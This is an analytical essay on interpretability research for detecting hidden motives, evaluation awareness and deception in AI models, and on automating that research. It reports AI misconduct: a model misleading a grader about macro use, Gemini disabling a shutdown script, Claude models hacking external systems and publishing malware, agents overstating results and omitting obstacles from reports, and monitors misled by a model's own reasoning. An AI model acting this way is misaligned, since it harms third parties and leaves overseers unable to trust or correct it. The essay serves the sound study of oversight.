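The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model used. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest of the description to match. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

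### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before that word. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

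The descriptions suggested that the model gave too much weight to the user's supposed native language. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

Another case looked like possible deception. A user asked the model to do a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions indicated that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

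In both cases, people had noticed the behaviour before they used the NLA, and they confirmed its suggestions by other means. A scan would also have to find problems that nobody had noticed. An example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to this. The model was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and to misleading it, and the model had mentioned neither.

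### Suspicions that the model did not mention

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't put into words. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that the engineer who was going to replace it was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. It chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

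To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and had an AI grader read the NLA's description of each token. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions indicated it. The table combines their results with figures from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

| Transcripts | Share showing awareness, according to the NLA |
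|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic staff using its coding tool, Claude Code | 4% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | less than 1% |

In the destructive-actions test, the model never mentioned being tested. In ten of 16 tests, the NLA detected awareness of being tested in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. In the blackmail test, however, the model said it was being tested more often than the NLA detected awareness, partly because the NLA's sample of 50 tokens was a small part of a long answer.

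Nobody can check these rates against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change its beliefs instead. The NLA's rate rose when they steered the model towards awareness of a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 tests, though some of the differences could be due to chance.

### False statements and false alarms

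NLAs often make false claims about the text the model was reading. For the couplet, the NLA quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Such errors occur partly because training does little to discourage them. If a passage is about Korean royal records, a description that names the wrong chronicle may still lead to a vector close to the right one. Further training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims.

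The researchers therefore give more weight to general themes than to details, and more to claims that recur at several tokens than to claims that appear at only one. They know these rules help because they checked claims about a text against the text itself, but they have no such record of a model's motives.

The NLA also can't show which part of an activation led to a statement. A linear probe just multiplies and adds, but the verbalizer is a complete language model and may infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that the verbalizer can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to detect. It could also miss something important, such as the trigger of a backdoor, if the model can't express it in words.

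False alarms can greatly inflate the awareness figures because each transcript has 50 chances to produce one. If one description in 100 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 40 percent of transcripts would count as aware. The low rate on claude.ai shows that errors are rarer than this in ordinary conversation, but they could still be this common in text that resembles a test. Both Claude Code transcripts that the NLA flagged were conversations about designing evaluations.

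One description that counted as awareness mentioned only that the text was consistent with the SWE-bench format, which a model could recognise without concluding that someone was testing it. The 4 percent for Claude Code comes from only 50 transcripts, so the true rate could be as high as about 14 percent, close to the 16 percent in the destructive-actions test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sensibly use the rates only to compare tests and conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

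### The auditing game with AI auditors

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the hidden motive, this time with an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They trained the agent's NLA and SAE only on general text. To win, the agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won between 12 and 15 percent of the time, while agents without one won less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. Using the SAE, agents found individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found an NLA description of it as a known bias of reward models.

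This is progress, because the NLA's training text did not mention the Oxford study. But the NLA began as a copy of the flawed model, which had been trained on the invented documents, so it may have drawn on what it had learned from them. The result also depended on the layer. The researchers trained the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer produced text that mentioned individual biases but not the motive. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

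Even with these advantages, the agents failed at least 85 percent of the time. If the runs were independent, ten audits would have a 72 to 80 percent chance of at least one success, but someone would still have to pick out the correct report. The game also didn't include an innocent model, so we can't tell from it how often an agent would wrongly accuse one. These results fall well short of Anthropic's 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems.

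The computation required is another obstacle. At 500 tokens per activation, describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, so they have to choose which passages to inspect.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By December 2025, Nanda's team had concluded that partial understanding was a better aim than full reverse engineering. In announcing the change, they wrote that they were disappointed by their own progress and that of others. They cited the persistent errors of SAEs, self-repair, and the cost of models designed to be interpretable. Meanwhile, frontier models had begun to work as agents, with long chains of reasoning and many calls to outside tools, which made their behaviour even harder to trace.

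The team also made the change because researchers can now study behaviour that was once hypothetical. Models now recognise when they are being tested, cheat on tasks and sometimes appear to scheme. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five years in case very powerful AI arrives that soon.

The team first chooses a goal that matters for future models, such as stopping them from behaving differently during tests. Researchers then find a proxy task, which they can measure on current models and which should indicate progress towards the goal. They start with the simplest methods, including prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering and probes, and develop new ones only if those fail. The team also allows curiosity-driven work, but suggests checking after about two weeks whether it has led to anything testable.

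Simple methods were enough to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was merely confused when it seemed to be preserving itself, and the team did not need to look at its activations. The model was solving a series of math problems and had been told that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether the task or the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown did, it always complied.

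The team regrets not working this way sooner. It spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs more accurate without knowing how accurate they had to be. It learned more from practical tests such as the one on harmful prompts.

### Breakthroughs and metrics

Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that nobody can plan them by working backwards from a practical goal. Even after developing his theory of mechanics, the commenter argued, Newton could not have predicted how it would change the world, and a ten-year limit might have discouraged him from working on it.

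Nanda's team concedes that this might be true and thinks some researchers should keep doing such work. But it argues that too many already do, so the next researcher would have more impact on a practical problem. That argument gets weaker as more researchers make that move. Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift in 2026, which strengthens the case for having someone continue the ambitious work.

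*The pragmatic interpretability trap* also objects that interpretability, which takes extra work, has to compete under the new approach with methods that ignore a model's internals. Researchers then keep the techniques that improve a score, whether or not those techniques help anyone understand the model. The post argues that researchers should commit either to understanding or to improving the score.

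Nanda's team replies, in effect, that researchers can measure understanding with tasks such as finding a hidden motive or predicting how a model will respond to a particular change. The team also warns against trusting a proxy too much. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test but fail on a model that deceives strategically.

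Still, the objection has some merit. When steering made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often, nobody could tell from the score alone whether the steering had removed the model's awareness of being tested or added a tendency to misbehave. To find out, researchers would have to at least partly understand what the steering direction represents. In defending the ambitious goal, Gao avoids this problem by measuring the explanation itself, though so far only on small models and narrow tasks.

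### Why Nanda expects scans to miss deception

Pragmatic methods aren't guaranteed to detect deception reliably either. In "Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI", Nanda argues that it is much easier to find evidence of deception than to show there is none.

He therefore recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence. How much a layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose three checks each miss 30 percent of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, 2.7 percent of deceptive models get past all three, compared with 30 percent if the checks always miss the same models. Inspecting a model's internals is most useful when it catches what people and monitors would miss by reading the model's words.

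### How developers found problems in 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of how it behaved in tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations that OpenAI did not name.

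Testers can detect both faults by comparing what a model did with its instructions and its own report. The precautions OpenAI describes for the earlier GPT-6 Astra also focus on behaviour and text. They include an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, and monitoring of all the model's actions, reasoning and other writing. OpenAI has not publicly said that inspecting activations contributed to its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

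Anthropic's September assessment describes the role of internal inspection in more detail. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the incidents with an AI search of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then ran a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

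The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public store for Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In July, Anthropic took these statements largely at face value, but one commentator, in *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, guessed that the models were rationalising. Anthropic's later experiments gave some support to that guess:

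| Method | Result for Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Show separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own | They judged 79% of it to come from real systems, compared with about 1% in the original reasoning |
| Add stronger hints that the internet was real | The model acknowledged this more often but acted much the same |
| State unambiguously that the target was on the public internet | The model no longer uploaded the package by the original route |
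| Compare activations with those that usually precede words of doubt, such as "perhaps" | A match at 11.6% of tokens in sentences calling the environment simulated, and 8.2% in a control |
| Read activations with an NLA | Signs that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model called it simulated |

The evidence in the last two rows comes from interpretability, and Anthropic calls it only weakly suggestive. The difference in doubt is small, and the NLA's 44 cases are hard to assess without knowing how often it gives the same signal when an environment really is simulated.

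The company did have a useful comparison for another model, an unreleased research system. When that model said it would not attack real targets but carried on, the NLA gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers. It gave no reliable sign when the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But an NLA phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe what the model is openly writing. Anthropic says it trusts its interpretability results less than written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience with the latter.

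Written reasoning can mislead a monitor, however. When Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A monitor that reads activations might be less easily misled, which is the best argument for having one. The company's probe classifiers for cyberattacks flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each of the three transcripts. But they also flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet, when hacking was part of the exercise, so they could not distinguish permitted hacking from unpermitted hacking.

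Anthropic's audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. A better way of reading activations would not have been enough to catch the problem in advance, because a model produces activations only in response to an input. Someone would still have had to put the model in a similar situation.

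## Whether AI researchers can finish the work in time

Eric Ho of Goodfire guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 researchers worldwide worked on interpretability full-time. AI systems can now supply far more labour than that, so when a working scan arrives depends heavily on which parts of the research those systems can do.

At the end of 2026, AI systems do best at work that is easy to check. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 agents running on the model checked the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by computer in 30 hours.

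Research inside an AI company is messier than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents complete 46 percent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task agents can handle in real laboratories is growing much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

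### Forty to a hundred months

Amodei's bet puts a reliable scan between April 2030 and April 2035, which is 40 to 100 months from December 2026. AI labour could bring those dates forward, but only for the part of the work it speeds up:

time left = T × ((1 − p) + p/s)

T is the time the work would otherwise take, p is the share of it that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. With s = 10, the dates are:

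| Share of the work that becomes ten times faster | Early end of the bet | Late end of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| None | April 2030 | April 2035 |
| Half | October 2028 | July 2031 |
| Nine-tenths | July 2027 | July 2028 |

If AI speeds up only half of the work, making that half a hundred times faster instead of ten times faster saves only two to five more months. The finish date then depends on the other half. Amodei may also have already counted on some AI help, since Anthropic was using an AI system to interpret features when he made the bet.

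Few studies have measured the speed-up. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But judging whether an explanation of a neural network has improved is much harder than timing a script.

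### How one model labels another

The standard way to automate interpretability follows OpenAI's 2023 neuron study. A language model writes an explanation of a neuron or an SAE latent, and a model then predicts the activations from that explanation alone. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose the actual activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the model predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the prediction misses the weaker response entirely. A prediction can therefore score highly without covering everything the neuron responds to.

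A version that takes less compute, called fuzzing, marks some tokens in a passage and asks a model whether they fit the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a serious flaw in how a widely used website builds these tests. The website cuts most of its positive examples so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9 percent of the time, with positive and negative examples weighted equally. Language models that read the explanations were right 83.8 percent of the time.

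The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. The rule's advantage is smaller under other assumptions about where they were. There is also little sign that the language models used the shortcut. On passages cut at random places, one scorer achieved a correlation of 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so the explanations contain information. But researchers can't trust a score until they compare it with what a rule could get without reading anything.

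### Agents that run experiments

Explaining a circuit requires experiments as well as examples. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyVE, an agent that observes a component, proposes what it does, and writes code to test the idea by changing the component's activations. If the test fails, the agent tries again, making at most three attempts in total.

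Khan and colleagues tested an agent on 84 small transformers, trained so that people know what each of 163 components does. The agent had to choose one of five roles for each component and describe each model's task. Always choosing the most common role would be right 44 percent of the time.

| Model behind the agent | Right role | Right task | Code that ran | Quality of test plans (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
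| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The stronger models nearly always proposed ideas that fitted what they had observed, but they failed more often at testing those ideas. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code crashed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that ran but tested less. Better programming should fix the crashes, and the models of December 2026 are already well ahead of these.

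Good scores on small models didn't guarantee success on a real one. In a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of ten components correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best at identifying tasks in the benchmark, explained only one. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer when the two were merely correlated.

Published circuits make a poor test of an agent because explanations of them may be in its training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that people had already explained. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component but did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results. The model also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the answers.

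Agents are much weaker at auditing whole models. With natural language autoencoders, they found a planted motive in at most 15 percent of attempts.

### What it costs to explain every neuron

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, or 1,638,400 in total. The cost of labelling one depends on how much text a model reads and writes. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives the formula:

cost = input price × (instruction tokens + example tokens) + output price × description tokens

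Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. At those prices, a label that takes 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens costs 2 cents. Chen puts the cost of scoring at $931 to about $3,600 per 100,000 features, or roughly 1 to 4 cents per feature. Five cents per neuron is therefore a reasonable estimate for a label and a score.

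Running experiments is a different job from explaining a neuron, and it costs more. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) reports 34 runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 worked on small, transparent models. The runs cost $449 in total, or about $13 each, which gives a rough price for an agent's session of experiments.

Neurons also work together. A model with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the neurons roughly quadruples the pairs. The table leaves out pairs within the same layer.

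| What the agents explain | How many | At 5 cents each | At $13 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron | 1.6 million | $82,000 | $21 million |
| Each neuron's 100 strongest connections | 164 million | $8 million | $2 billion |
| Every pair in different layers | 1.3 trillion | $66 billion | $17 trillion |
| Every group of three neurons | 730 quadrillion | $37 quadrillion | far more than the world's wealth |

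The median researcher at OpenAI uses $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, so labelling every neuron would cost about as much as one researcher's agent use over 34 days. Agents are cheap enough that this part of the task is practically solved. They could also test the strongest connections of every neuron, at least in simple ways.

Examining every pair of neurons is still too expensive, although prices are falling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. If prices fell a hundredfold, examining every pair would cost $660 million. A model with ten times as many neurons would have about a hundred times as many pairs, which would bring the cost back to $66 billion, not including the cost of examining larger groups.

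Most pairs of neurons hardly affect each other on ordinary text, but researchers can safely skip those pairs only if they know that the pairs don't matter on unusual text either. A backdoor could depend on a connection that ranks far below a neuron's hundred strongest until the trigger appears.

People can afford to check the labels if they check only a sample. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a way to choose which images to show people who are judging explanations of neurons in image models. Together with other savings, this method cut the estimated cost of one study from $108,000 to $720. People can use a sample to estimate how many labels are wrong, but not to find all the wrong ones. If 3 percent of the labels for Qwen3-32B were wrong, 49,000 neurons would be mislabeled.

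### Whether understanding compounds

The estimate is based on every neuron being a separate job that takes a fixed amount of work. Cammarata, who wants researchers to run experiments "at agentic scale", compares the work to a crossword, in which each answer helps with the next. If he is right, agents could use the neurons they already understand to predict what another one does, and investigate further only when the prediction fails.

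This also helps researchers find mistakes. Suppose a neuron's label is "Colorado", but its strongest inputs come from neurons labelled "tornado" and "hail". Then at least one label is probably incomplete, and an agent can investigate.

Errors can compound too. If an explanation depends on ten earlier labels, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 percent. Whether knowledge or error accumulates faster depends on how often researchers catch mistakes when they test their explanations against the network.

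Neither HyVE nor the agent that Haklay and colleagues tested can settle this, because both examined each component separately. A direct test would be to let agents work through one model and measure whether the hundred-thousandth neuron takes less work to explain than the first, and whether its explanation is as accurate.

### What carries over to the next model

Developers replace their models quickly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both appeared in September 2026, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

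If explaining a model from scratch takes 24 months and a new version arrives every two months, researchers can keep up only if about 92 percent of each explanation still holds for the next version. Some of the work would not need repeating. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so one explanation of the network would serve for both. If developers make a new version by training an existing model a little further, most of its neurons may also keep their functions.

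Models trained separately share less. Haklay and colleagues list published circuits for the Mary and John task in two small models. The GPT-2 small circuit has 18 heads in six groups, and the Pythia-160M circuit has 14 heads in seven. Even versions of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random starting numbers needed different numbers of heads. Familiar labels for heads can also mislead. Earlier researchers described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but it attended most to that token in only 42 percent of 150 examples.

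Goodfire is more optimistic, because different models seem to represent concepts in similar ways. Cammarata reports that neurons in Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters, are about as legible as those in Qwen3-32B. That suggests his methods carry over to the larger model, but it doesn't mean the two models have the same neurons or circuits.

Keeping labels up to date looks less difficult given the cost estimate. At an estimated $82,000 for a model the size of Qwen3-32B, researchers can relabel every version from scratch, or use old labels as guesses and test them. Keeping up is much harder for explanations of how large numbers of neurons work together, because these cost more and are the part most likely to change between models.

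### Weak research judgement

Labelling neurons requires little judgement because a person has already decided what to do. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), the coordinating agent's instructions forbid it to invent new tasks. Full reverse engineering would need agents that can notice when a method is failing and think of a better one.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

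*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs gave no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An agent doing interpretability research could make a similar mistake if it ablates a component, sees no effect, and concludes that the component is irrelevant when another has taken over its function.

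In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the agents had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. The better agent achieved only 15 percent of the paper's improvement, after adjusting for how long its method took and excluding gains from lucky reruns. Agents' judgement may improve quickly, as their other abilities have. Until it does, people have to choose the questions, and the 150 or so specialists will limit the pace of the work however many agents they can afford.

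### Trusting an explanation from a similar system

Both agents in that test also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. Inc. Russia describes a similar problem in a Carnegie Mellon University test, where about 114 of 135 AI-written research papers failed a scientific integrity check, mostly because they described work the system had not done. An AI judge did the check, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

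The problem is worse in interpretability because the explainer may resemble the model it inspects and may share its blind spots. If the model is deceptive, a copy of it could label its most important parts as harmless. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

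Testing explanations by intervention is the best reply, because nobody has to trust the explainer. Suppose an agent claims that a neuron only recognises Colorado. Ordinary software can replace the neuron's activations with the ones this claim predicts, as Tigges and colleagues did. If the model then behaves differently on text that isn't about Colorado, the claim is wrong. Haklay and colleagues propose a related check based on whether components that supposedly do the same job are interchangeable, which needs no human answer key.

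However, the agent must not be free to skip the test. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, 31 of their circuits without HyVE's fixed procedure. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other four guessed the task from examples without loading the model. Its descriptions of the tasks were as accurate as HyVE's, so someone who read only the answers would not have noticed that it had skipped the test.

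Researchers can make cheating harder by recording the agent's prediction before the test, choosing the inputs themselves, and running the intervention with software the agent can't alter. They can also use an agent from another developer, and include models with known flaws to see whether the agent reports those flaws. These checks don't cover untested inputs, such as a backdoor's trigger.

The agents that checked Fermat's Last Theorem didn't have to be trustworthy, because a proof checker examines every step. The nearest equivalent for neural networks is a proof that bounds a model's behaviour on all inputs, like those Gross and colleagues wrote by hand for tiny transformers. Agents could probably write such proofs. But the guarantees in those proofs weakened wherever the explanation of the model was inexact, so more work helps only if it produces a more exact explanation.
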